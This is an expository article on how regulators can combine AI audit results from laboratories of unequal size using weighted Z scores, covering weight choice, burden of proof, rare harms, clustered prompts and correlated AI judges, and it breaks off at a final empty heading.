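# Combining AI audit results from laboratories of unequal size with weighted Z scores

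## Several laboratories, one model, one combined score

The weighted Z method combines the results of several independent tests of one hypothesis into a single result. It converts each result to a common scale, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the products. Researchers use it mainly in meta-analysis, the joint analysis of separate studies, when they have each study's result but cannot pool the raw data.

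AI audits can raise the same problem. Several laboratories, meaning organisations independent of the model's developer, may test one model on different numbers of cases. A case is one scored test item, such as a prompt and the model's response. Someone, perhaps a regulator, then has to combine the laboratories' results into one verdict, and the choice of weights can determine that verdict.

In an invented example, a rule allows a model to fail on at most 5% of cases. Laboratory A finds 11 failures in 100 cases (11%), laboratory B finds 30 in 400 (7.5%), and laboratory C finds 125 in 2,500 (5%). The failure rates at the two smaller laboratories are over the limit, and the rate at the largest is exactly at it.

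### From failure counts to Z scores

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if the data would be unlikely were it true. In the example, the null hypothesis is that the model complies, meaning that its true failure rate, over all the cases a laboratory might have drawn, is no higher than 5%. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% might fail three times in one batch of 100 cases and eight times in another. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the simplest calculation for an AI benchmark, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For pass-or-fail cases with a true failure rate of 5%, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.218. The standard error is therefore 2.18 percentage points for A, 1.09 for B and 0.44 for C.

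A laboratory's Z score is the distance between its result and the null hypothesis, in standard errors. A's failure rate is 6 points above the limit and its standard error is 2.18 points, so its Z score is 6 / 2.18 = 2.75. The one-sided p-value is the probability that a model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would do at least this badly by chance.

| Laboratory | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Standard error | Z score | One-sided p-value |
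|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 11 | 11% | 2.18 points | 2.75 | 0.003 |
| B | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 1.09 points | 2.29 | 0.011 |
| C | 2,500 | 125 | 5% | 0.44 points | 0 | 0.5 |

These standard errors assume a true failure rate of 5%, the limit, because a p-value is a probability under the null hypothesis. Using the observed failure rates instead would lower A's score to 1.92 and B's to 1.90. The p-values also use a normal approximation, which is rough for A because a model at the limit would produce only five failures there on average. An exact binomial calculation gives A a p-value of about 0.011 instead of 0.003. The example keeps the simpler figures because exact ones would lower the combined scores somewhat but would not change any verdict.

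The p-values need to be one-sided. Zaykin (2011) points out in *Optimally weighted Z-test is a powerful method for combining probabilities* that two-sided p-values don't show direction, so two studies with opposite findings can both have small p-values and appear to agree. Suppose C had found 100 failures instead of 125. Its failure rate would be 4% and its Z score −2.29, the same size as B's but with the opposite sign. Both laboratories would have a two-sided p-value of 0.022, and combining these would count C's good result as further evidence against the model. One-sided p-values preserve the sign, so C's result would count in the model's favor.

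### How the weights change the verdict

The combined score is the sum of weight times Z score over all laboratories, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

combined score = (w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂ + w₃Z₃) / √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)

The person combining the results can work from a one-sided p-value from each laboratory, without access to its prompts or transcripts. Zaykin's version of the formula converts each p-value to a Z score using Z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

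The division puts the combined score on the same scale as a single Z score. If the model's true failure rate is exactly 5%, each Z score approximately follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying a Z score by a fixed weight w changes its variance to w². Variances of independent quantities add, so the weighted sum has variance w₁² + w₂² + w₃², and dividing the sum by the square root of this variance makes its variance 1. A sum of independent normal quantities is also normal. The combined score therefore approximately follows the standard normal distribution whatever the weights are, as long as nobody chose them based on the results. High scores are even rarer if the true rate is below 5%, so the calculation at 5% covers the whole null hypothesis.

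Independence matters just as much, because laboratories that share prompts or use the same AI model to grade responses may make the same errors. If the correlation r between each pair of Z scores is known, Zaykin's correction adds 2wᵢwⱼr for every pair of laboratories to the sum under the square root. With equal weights and a correlation of 0.2 between every pair, the combined score in the example would fall from 2.91 to 2.46. Finding the correlation is harder than applying the correction, and anyone who wrongly assumes a correlation of zero will overstate the evidence against the model.

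Assume that the three laboratories are independent and that a regulator declares the model non-compliant when the combined p-value is below 0.05, meaning a combined score above 1.645. The table shows the results of applying three sets of weights to the same Z scores. The fourth column gives C's influence share, which is C's squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Weights | Values for A, B, C | Combined score | C's influence share | p-value | Verdict |
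|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1, 1, 1 | 2.91 | 33% | 0.002 | Non-compliant |
| Square root of number of cases | 10, 20, 50 | 1.34 | 83% | 0.09 | Compliance stands |
| Number of cases | 100, 400, 2,500 | 0.47 | 97% | 0.32 | Compliance stands |

Every row uses the same evidence, 166 failures in 3,000 cases. With equal weights, the regulator would reject compliance even at a stricter threshold of 0.01, but with square-root weights, the usual choice because they give every case equal influence, it could not reject compliance at 0.05. If the weights equal the number of cases, A and B together have less than 3% of the influence, so their high failure rates barely affect the result.

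The threshold matters less here than the gap between the scores. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 would reverse the square-root verdict, because its p-value is 0.09, but no customary threshold would give the first and last rows the same verdict. An instruction simply to "combine the laboratories' results" therefore doesn't determine the verdict.

### Who has to prove what

All these verdicts also depend on making compliance the null hypothesis. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat that choice as the statistical counterpart of a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn the null hypothesis.

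When auditors presume compliance, they bear the burden of proof. The developer benefits from a low combined score and also from a weak test, because a test with few cases seldom rejects that presumption. Laboratory A, working alone at the 0.05 threshold, would need at least 9 failures in its 100 cases to declare the model non-compliant. A model with a true failure rate of 8%, well over the limit, would reach 9 failures only about 40% of the time. Laboratory C would catch the same model almost every time.

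Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They say the law requires statistically significant audits without specifying a null hypothesis. If the null is compliance, employers do best by releasing as little historical data as they can. The wording is also flawed because a significant result can only reject a null hypothesis, never confirm it. An employer with an unbiased tool could supply data for years without obtaining a "significant" finding of no bias. For the same reason, the score of 1.34 in the example does not prove that the model complies, only that the laboratories have not shown that it fails to comply.

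The test can also start from the opposite presumption, with the null hypothesis that the model fails on more than 5% of cases. The developer then needs strong evidence of safety to overturn it, which at the 0.05 threshold means a combined score below −1.645. Laboratory C's results alone would be enough if it found 107 or fewer failures in 2,500 cases. Laboratory A could find at most one failure in 100, and a compliant model with a true failure rate of 4% would achieve this less than one time in ten. A developer with a good model therefore benefits from larger tests, because with too little evidence the presumption against the model stands.

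Under this second burden, the developer in the example fails to prove compliance whichever weights the regulator uses, because all three combined scores are above zero.

A clean test result needs many more cases to justify releasing a model when the possible harm is rare and severe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many. If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, a clean result needs at least 915 cases for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 92,097. Even with no failures, Laboratories A and B would have too few cases to meet the lower requirement.

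There is still a serious case for moving the burden of proof to developers. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, observe that regulators usually have to prove non-compliance, but developers hold the private information about data, training and design and so have room to evade. Any finite sample is also noisy, so a model that fails on one draw of cases may pass on the next. They propose a financial form of the burden, in which a developer pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence whose value depends on the test evidence. The terms are set so that a non-compliant developer cannot expect to earn the fee back. If the burden shifts to developers, however, compliant models will fail whenever testing is thin, and Cen and Alur make the choice depend on the context of each audit.

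An auditor can also test both claims. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) sets up one null hypothesis in the model's favour and an opposing one in the auditor's. Since the two cannot both be true, testing each at 0.05 keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at 0.05. In the running example, this would add a third possible verdict, "undecided", which would apply to the square-root score of 1.34 because it is too low to show non-compliance and far too high to show compliance. That seems a more accurate description of 166 failures in 3,000 cases than either "pass" or "fail". The regulator would still have to decide what happens to an undecided model, which raises the question of presumption again. The running example keeps compliance as the null hypothesis.

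### Origin and present use

Zaykin traces the unweighted method to *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of army life by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and colleagues, and the weights to a 1958 paper by Tamás Lipták. Many statisticians therefore call it Stouffer's method, or Lipták's method when the weights differ. Another method, Ronald Fisher's, adds up the logarithms of the p-values. According to Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, analysts who want weights commonly prefer Stouffer's method because the weighted sum still follows a normal distribution under the null hypothesis, whereas the weighted forms of the other common methods have less convenient distributions.

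The formula is still used well outside the social sciences. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) applies it with equal weights to merge several warning signals from one region. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026), which compares prompting strategies for moral reasoning in language models, uses Stouffer's method to combine results across models so that the models with the largest evaluation budgets do not dominate the overall p-value.

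The closest proposal in AI evaluation comes from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which suggests a weighted Z score for comparing two language models across many benchmarks. Wang considers both equal and square-root weights and recommends equal ones as a baseline, partly because different benchmarks may measure different abilities. That reason is weaker when laboratories all test one model against one rule, though less so if each laboratory defines failure differently.

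No regulator or audit scheme appears to use the method for AI audits as of December 2026, but official bodies do test models jointly. In the third joint exercise of an international network of AI institutes, members including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). For the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, define the pass rate as the number of tasks that human evaluators marked as passes divided by the total. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, according to UK AISI, the British institute. The exercise aimed to improve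 testing methods, and participants did not have to judge whether the models were compliant.

New audit laws in the United States have not filled the gap. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor will examine the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls, a broader task than counting failures. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's law on independent verification organisations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures and to act on the selection and regulation of these organisations by January 2028.

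## Why the usual weight is the square root of the sample size

Square-root weights are justified because they give the same answer as a single test on all the laboratories' cases together, and because they offer the best chance of catching a model that breaks the rule equally often at every laboratory.

### The same answer as one large test

Suppose the regulator pooled all 3,000 cases and ran one test. There are 166 failures, a failure rate of 5.53%. The standard error is 0.218 / √3,000, or 0.398 percentage points, so the result lies 0.533 / 0.398 = 1.34 standard errors above the limit, which is the same score that square-root weights gave.

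The two scores always agree when laboratories test pass-or-fail cases against one limit. If a laboratory finds x failures in n cases, its Z score is

Z = (x − 0.05n) / (0.218 × √n)

The numerator of Z is the number of failures beyond what the limit allows, which is 6 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. Multiplying Z by √n cancels the √n in the denominator and leaves (x − 0.05n) / 0.218. The weighted sum is the total excess of 16 failures divided by 0.218, or 73.4. The squared weights are the numbers of cases, which add up to 3,000, so the combined Z is 73.4 / √3,000, or 1.34.

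With any other weights, a failure counts for more at some laboratories than at others. With equal weights, one more failure at A raises the combined score five times as much as one more failure at C. If the weights equal the number of cases, a failure at C counts five times as much as one at A.

Zaykin derives the same match for averages of measurements, but there it is only approximate, because each study has to estimate its own standard deviation. In a pass-or-fail test, the limit fixes the standard deviation. Lyu, Rosenfeld and Wilder (2025), in *Federated epidemic surveillance*, start from counts, as an audit would. They wanted to detect surges in disease without hospitals sharing patient numbers, so each hospital reports only a p-value from a binomial test. To reproduce the test on the pooled counts, they had to weight each hospital by the square root of its share of the total. On real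 COVID-19 admissions, at a setting where one alarm in ten was false, even the simplest version of Stouffer's method recovered 95% of the surges visible in the pooled data, compared with 62% for the largest hospital in each area used alone.

### The best chance of catching a failing model

Lipták's original advice, which Zaykin quotes, was to weight each study by the difference it could be expected to find, divided by the standard deviation of its statistic. If only the sample sizes are known, Lipták recommended using their square roots. In 2009, Won and colleagues proved more formally that the first kind of weight gives the greatest power, which is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

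The running example shows why the advice leads to square roots. Suppose the model's true failure rate is 6%, one point over the limit. A laboratory's expected Z score is then √n × 0.01 / 0.218, which is 0.46 for A, 0.92 for B and 2.29 for C. The effect, 0.01 / 0.218, is the same for all three, so their expected scores are proportional to √n, in the ratio 10 : 20 : 50.

If μ is a laboratory's expected Z score and w is its weight, the expected combined score is the sum of w × μ divided by the square root of the sum of w². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the sum of μ², and it reaches that maximum only when the weights are proportional to the μ's. The variance of the combined score is the same for any choice of weights, so the weights that give the highest expected score also give the greatest power. The best weights don't depend on the size of the effect.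 A true rate of 7%, for example, would double every μ and leave their proportions unchanged.

The same reasoning measures what other weights waste. Their efficiency is the squared ratio of the expected score they give to the best possible one:

efficiency = (sum of w√n)² / (sum of w² × total number of cases)

Expected scores grow with the square root of the number of cases, so squaring the ratio gives efficiency as a share of the cases. In the example, the efficiency of equal weights is (10 + 20 + 50)² / (3 × 3,000), or 71%. The regulator would do as well with square-root weights and 2,133 cases, so equal weighting in effect wastes the other 867.

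| Weights | Efficiency | Equivalent number of cases | Expected score at a true rate of 6% | Power at the 0.05 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71% | 2,133 | 2.12 | 67% |
| Square root of number of cases | 100% | 3,000 | 2.51 | 79% |
| Number of cases | 93% | 2,797 | 2.43 | 76% |

Equal weights were the only ones of the three to reject compliance in the example, even though they have the least power. Power is an average over all the results that a model with one true failure rate might produce. Failure rates of 11%, 7.5% and 5% would be unusual under such a model, and they happen to be highest where equal weights count each failure most. The higher score therefore doesn't show that equal weights are better at detecting non-compliance, though the pattern may be a sign that the laboratories were not measuring the same thing.

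### The mistake of weighting by the sample size itself

Many researchers weight Z scores by n when they should use √n. The mistake is natural, because n is the right weight for averaging the laboratories' failure rates. But a Z score is a failure rate divided by its standard error, which already multiplies the rate by √n. Weighting the Z score by another √n therefore gives the failure rate a total weight of n. Weighting it by n gives a total of n√n, so C's failure rate counts 125 times as much as A's when C has only 25 times as many cases.

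The mistake affected a small dispute among evolutionary biologists. Whitlock (2005), in *Combining probability from independent tests*, used simulations to argue that the weighted Z method performs better than both Fisher's method and the unweighted Z method. Chen (2011), in *Is the weighted z-test the best method for combining probabilities*, replied that a generalised form of Fisher's method performed better still. Zaykin noticed that both had weighted the Z scores by n instead of its square root.

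Zaykin repeated the comparison with eight studies, each twice as large as the one before, from 10 observations to 1,280. Zaykin ran 30,000 simulations, drawing every observation from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With a true mean of 0.05, the test on the pooled data had a power of 0.807 at the 5% level. Square-root weights also gave a power of 0.807, and Chen's preferred method gave 0.806. The p-values from square-root weights had a correlation of at least 99% with those from the pooled data.

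The efficiency formula explains both earlier results. In this design, weights of n have an efficiency of 90% and equal weights 64%, so Whitlock was right that weighting helps, even though n is not the best weight. Using n instead of √n would lower the power from about 0.81 to 0.77, so another method could have more power than Whitlock's. Chen's method converts each p-value to a chi-square value with n degrees of freedom. For large n, this value is approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to √n, so the method implicitly applies square-root weights.

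The loss from weighting by n is modest in both designs, which may explain why the error persists. *A Network-Based Approach to Prioritize Results from Genome-Wide Association Studies* gives the sample size as the usual weight in the formula. Joseph, Mbatchou and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics*, also describe a sum "weighted by the sample sizes", but the formula below that sentence correctly uses square roots. If a regulator based an audit rule on the sentence instead of the formula, the combined score in the running example would be 0.47 instead of the correct 1.34.

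An error in the denominator distorts the result far more. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy give the variance of the weighted sum under the null hypothesis as the sum of the weights, but it should be the sum of the squared weights, as in the formula for the combined score. With equal weights of 1, the two sums are identical, so nobody would notice the error. With weights of 10, 20 and 50, the printed version divides 73.4 by √80 instead of √3,000 and gives a combined score of 8.2, which would look like overwhelming evidence against the model.

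### Unequal noise

Lipták's rule gives √n weights only if single cases are equally noisy in every laboratory. Zaykin also simulated studies whose standard deviations ranged from 0.75 to 2.75, with a true mean of 0.07. At the 5% level, square-root weights had a power of 0.743, and weights equal to the inverse of each study's estimated standard error had a power of 0.784. The test on the pooled data had a power of only 0.618, because it gave the noisiest observations as much weight as the most precise ones. Agreement with the pooled test is therefore a reason to choose a set of weights only when pooling the data is appropriate.

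For pass-or-fail cases the distinction disappears. At the limit every case has the same standard deviation of 0.218, so the inverse standard errors of A, B and C are in the ratio 10 : 20 : 50, the same as the square roots of their sample sizes. The distinction would matter if the laboratories graded responses on a scale, say from 0 for harmless to 10 for catastrophic, and one laboratory's graders were more erratic than another's. It also matters if someone calculates the standard errors from the observed failure rates, because finding many failures would then reduce a laboratory's weight.

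### What the two arguments assume

Both arguments assume that the laboratories test the same hypothesis, here that the failure rate is no higher than 5%, and that they draw their cases from the same population. If A specialises in attempts to trick the model and C uses ordinary customer questions, they are not measuring the same failure rate. *Powerful p-value combination methods to detect incomplete association* makes a similar point about genetics, where researchers demonstrated the advantage of weighting on studies with identically distributed effects, but real populations often differ.

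Laboratories also have to score responses the same way. A laboratory that counts a half-answered harmful request as a failure will report a higher rate than one that counts only complete answers, even if both send the same prompts. The effect in the formula for μ then differs between laboratories, and √n is no longer the best weight. When Zaykin let the true means vary between studies, weights based on the true standardised effects raised the power from 0.812 to 0.872. Nobody knows the true effects before an audit, and estimating them from the results being combined would invalidate the test.

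The results must also be independent, both between laboratories and between the cases within each laboratory. Near-copies of one prompt are not independent cases. Finally, the normal approximation behind the Z scores must hold. It is reasonable with a 5% limit and hundreds of cases, but it fails badly for rare harms.

### Rare harms and laboratories that find nothing

Suppose the same three laboratories also test for a severe harm, such as usable instructions for a weapon, that the rule allows in at most 1 case in 1,000. A and B find no failures, but C finds 10 in its 2,500 cases, four times the permitted rate.

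For the pooled excess of 10 − 3 = 7 failures, the simple formula for Z scores still gives a combined score of 4.04 and a p-value of about 0.00003. An exact binomial test on 10 failures in 3,000 cases gives a p-value of about 0.001, roughly forty times as large. The normal distribution is symmetrical, but a count with an average of 3 cannot fall below zero and has a long upper tail, so high counts occur by chance more often than the formula implies. Joseph and colleagues faced the same problem in genetic studies of rare diseases, including a thyroid cancer dataset with 630 healthy people for every patient. They replaced the normal approximation with a more accurate one because the normal approximation can produce too many false positives when cases are so scarce.

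Calculating an exact p-value for each laboratory and converting it to a Z score does not solve the problem. A found no failures, and the probability of finding zero or more is 1, which converts to a Z score of minus infinity. The combined score is then also minus infinity under any positive weights, regardless of C's ten failures. Yet A's result is unremarkable, since a model exactly at the limit would pass all 100 of A's cases 90% of the time.

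A common remedy is the mid-p-value, which includes only half the probability of the observed result. Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson (2015), in *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values*, define it as the average of the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed and the probability of a strictly more extreme result. For A these are 1 and 0.095, so its mid-p-value is 0.548 and its Z score is slightly below zero.

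| Laboratory | Cases | Failures | Exact p-value | Z score from exact p-value | Mid-p-value | Z score from mid-p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 1 | −∞ | 0.548 | −0.12 |
| B | 400 | 0 | 1 | −∞ | 0.665 | −0.43 |
| C | 2,500 | 10 | 0.0003 | 3.46 | 0.0002 | 3.59 |

With square-root weights, the scores in the last column combine to 3.10. This gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is very close to that of the exact test on the pooled counts. B's clean result also counts more in the model's favour than A's, as it should, because B ran four times as many cases.

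Mid-p-values give a weaker guarantee against false alarms than ordinary p-values. If A had found a single failure, its mid-p-value would have been 0.0499, just under the threshold. A model exactly at the limit would produce at least one failure in A's 100 cases 9.5% of the time, so A alone would reject such a model almost twice as often as the intended 5%. For a single test, the false-alarm rate can be at most twice the threshold, according to Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues, who also derive bounds on the rate when several mid-p-values are combined. These bounds work best with many tests. Under the simplest one, three laboratories' mid-p-values would have to average about 0.09 or less to reach significance at 0.05. In the rare-harm example they average 0.40, so a regulator that insisted on this guarantee could not act on C's ten failures.

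Contador and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*, propose a more refined correction. Finding no failures at A corresponds to the whole range of p-values from 0.095 to 1. They replace the single Z score at the end of that range with the average over all of it, which is −0.19 for A and −0.54 for B. The adjusted scores vary less than a standard normal variable. The variance of A's is only about 0.34, so a test that assumed a variance of 1 would reject too rarely. Contador and Wu therefore calculate the adjusted scores' actual variance and use it in the denominator. In one set of their simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to its nominal value when they combined more than about ten p-values, but with fewer, as in an audit of three laboratories, it could be slightly too high or too low.

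Fisher's method avoids the infinity, since the logarithm of 1 is zero and a laboratory with a p-value of 1 adds nothing to the sum. Lyu and colleagues found it more reliable than Stouffer's method when counts were small. It still loses power with each uninformative laboratory, because the threshold rises with the number of p-values. In the rare-harm example it gives a p-value of 0.012, about ten times that of the pooled test. The loss can be much greater. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues searched records of about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory for one used in a staged cyber-attack. Fisher's method with ordinary p-values ranked that computer joint 8,118th in order of suspicion, while mid-p-values with the researchers' own limit ranked it second.

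All these corrections are meant to recover what the raw counts would show directly. If the laboratories report their failures and numbers of cases, and the assumptions behind square-root weights hold, the regulator should add up the counts and run one exact binomial test. This test needs no weights, and a laboratory with no failures adds its cases to the total. In the main example, with 166 failures in 3,000 cases, the exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10 and the combined score gives 0.09, so neither result rejects compliance.

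Confidentiality is seldom a reason to prefer Z scores for pass-or-fail audits. A regulator needs each laboratory's number of cases to set the weights, and anyone who knows that number, the limit and the exact p-value can work out the number of failures. A laboratory can report both counts without revealing its prompts or transcripts. The weighted Z method is more useful when a result is not a simple count, for instance because a laboratory graded responses on a scale or sampled some kinds of prompt more heavily and adjusted its estimate to compensate. The number of cases may then be a poor guide to the result's precision, and the inverse of a properly calculated standard error is a safer weight than √n.

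## What counts as a test case

A results file has one row for every scored response. The arguments for a √n weight justify using the number of rows as n only if the rows are independent. Laboratories often add rows by rewording a prompt, asking the model the same question several times, or having several AI judges score one answer, and each row added this way provides less information than a new question would.

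### Near-copies of one prompt

Suppose laboratory C made its 2,500 prompts by writing 250 templates and phrasing each one ten ways. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly results within a template are related. It is 0 if the model's failures on the paraphrases are independent and 1 if the paraphrases always pass or fail together. With a failure rate of 5% and ρ = 0.5, a paraphrase has a 52.5% chance of failing once another paraphrase of the same template has failed.

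If a single case has variance σ², the number of failures among the m cases of one template has variance mσ² from the cases themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. The total is mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The last factor is the design effect, a term from survey statistics for the ratio of the actual variance to the variance of a simple random sample. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the number of fully independent cases that would carry the same information:

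effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

C's design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so its 2,500 prompts carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. Its weight falls from 50 to √455, or 21.3, and its influence share falls from 83% to 48%. The combined score becomes 73.4 / √(100 + 400 + 455) = 2.38, with a p-value of 0.009. The regulator could not reject compliance at the earlier score of 1.34 but can at 2.38, even though no laboratory has found more failures.

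C's Z score needs the same correction. Clustering makes C's standard error √5.5 = 2.35 times as large, so its Z score should shrink by that factor. In the running example this makes no difference because C's Z score is zero. If C had found 100 failures instead of 125, it would decide the verdict:

| Correction for clustering | C's weight | C's Z score | Combined score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
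| None | 50 | −2.29 | −0.75 | Compliance stands |
| Weight only | 21.3 | −2.29 | 0.79 | Compliance stands |
| Weight and Z score | 21.3 | −0.98 | 1.70 | Non-compliant |

Without the full correction, the regulator also gets too many false alarms. C's uncorrected Z score has a variance of 5.5 instead of 1, so the combined score varies too much. A regulator using the 0.05 threshold would reject a model exactly at the limit about 23% of the time with no correction and 18% of the time after correcting only the weight.

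Clustering also undermines the exact binomial test on the pooled counts, which treats all 3,000 cases as independent. Correcting the variance of the pooled count gives a valid score of 0.61, but the test is weak because it still gives each of C's near-copies the same weight as one of A's prompts. If the true failure rate were 6%, the corrected test would flag the model 31% of the time, compared with 41% for the weighted score based on effective numbers. Calculations from the raw counts had put the chance of detection at 79%.

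Near-copies turn up in real test sets. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, includes a check on its own 200 harmful queries. The 66 queries from one biology benchmark fell into 28 groups, the largest with 12 near-copies. Counting each group once leaves 162 queries. By that count, a confidence interval that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200 / 162) = 1.11.

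That calculation matches the formula with ρ = 1 and m equal to the average group size, 1.23. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls the average a reasonable approximation when clusters differ in size. For these queries the average is too low, because a group of 12 affects the overall harm rate far more than a single query does. A more accurate m is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of cases, which is 486 / 200 = 2.43. If near-copies always passed or failed together, the 200 queries would count as only 82 independent ones, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. For the queries to count as 162, the evaluator would have to average the results within each group first.

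### Asking the same question again

Wang divides the uncertainty in a language model's score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to the same question. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise but not data noise, so Wang objects to error bars that show only how much scores vary between runs. The exception is a test meant to measure performance on its exact questions, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions.

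Repeated answers form clusters, just as paraphrases do, and the same formula applies. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Treating every run as an independent case would give a confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems. Even unlimited runs would make the correct interval only 14% narrower than one run per problem for the median model, and 23% narrower for the model that gained most.

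If C had written 500 prompts and asked each one five times, a correlation of 0.744 would make its 2,500 responses count as 629 cases. One answer per prompt would have counted as 500, so the 2,000 extra responses would add as much information as 129 new prompts. However many times C repeated each prompt, the total could not exceed 500 / 0.744, or 672.

Repetition can still be worthwhile when prompts are expensive. Zhou and colleagues estimate that it becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and that five runs are best when it costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from an international network of AI institutes, likewise recommends balancing the number of test items and repeated trials against the budget. Even two or three answers per prompt also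 let a laboratory estimate the correlation between answers, which it cannot do from one.

These figures come from programming problems, with the models set to answer fairly predictably. More random answers would lower the correlation and make repetition more useful. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, which seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but Wang was comparing pairs of models on the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both models' scores, so much of the data noise cancels out. An audit compares one model with a fixed limit, so the data noise doesn't cancel.

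A rule also has to specify whether its limit applies to prompts or to responses. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

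NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's work on benchmark statistics, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all similar questions. The running example needs generalized accuracy because its null hypothesis concerns every case that a laboratory might have drawn.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates generalized accuracy by fitting generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each question's difficulty and separate the variation between questions from the variation between answers to the same question. In one comparison, the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and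 on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their performance differed more from question to question. Repeating the table problems would therefore add less information than repeating the logic problems.

### Panels of AI judges

Laboratories with thousands of responses to grade often use AI judges, and some let several models vote. The judges' errors overlap heavily. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly on whether one followed from or contradicted the other. The study treated the majority label from 100 people as the correct answer for each pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding equally correlated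 judges could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the votes, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

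Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same kind of material in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and found that 32 judges supplied only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Repeated ratings from a single judge add even less. Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected ten ratings per answer from each of seven models in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. On the part of their test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a model's ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

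Nine judges would not add cases even if they were perfectly independent. Their 22,500 verdicts would establish more reliably which of C's 2,500 responses were failures, but would not show how the model answers prompts that C never sent. The weight should therefore use the effective number of cases, not the effective number of votes on each response.

Errors that the judges share can also bias the failure rate, and a larger sample does not remove this bias. Suppose a panel catches every real failure but also marks 1% of acceptable responses as failures. A model with a true failure rate of 5% then appears to have a rate of 5.95%. With 100 independent prompts, laboratory A alone would wrongly reject this model about 14% of the time. With 2,500 prompts, laboratory C would do so about 70% of the time, because its larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Square-root weights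 would give C's result the most influence.

High agreement between AI judges and people is not enough to prevent false positives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which statistical tests on raw AI scores produced too many of them. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people grade a small sample as well and using the differences between their scores and the AI's to correct the estimate. The correction adds uncertainty, so a laboratory's weight should depend on the standard error after correction.

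### How much one case can show

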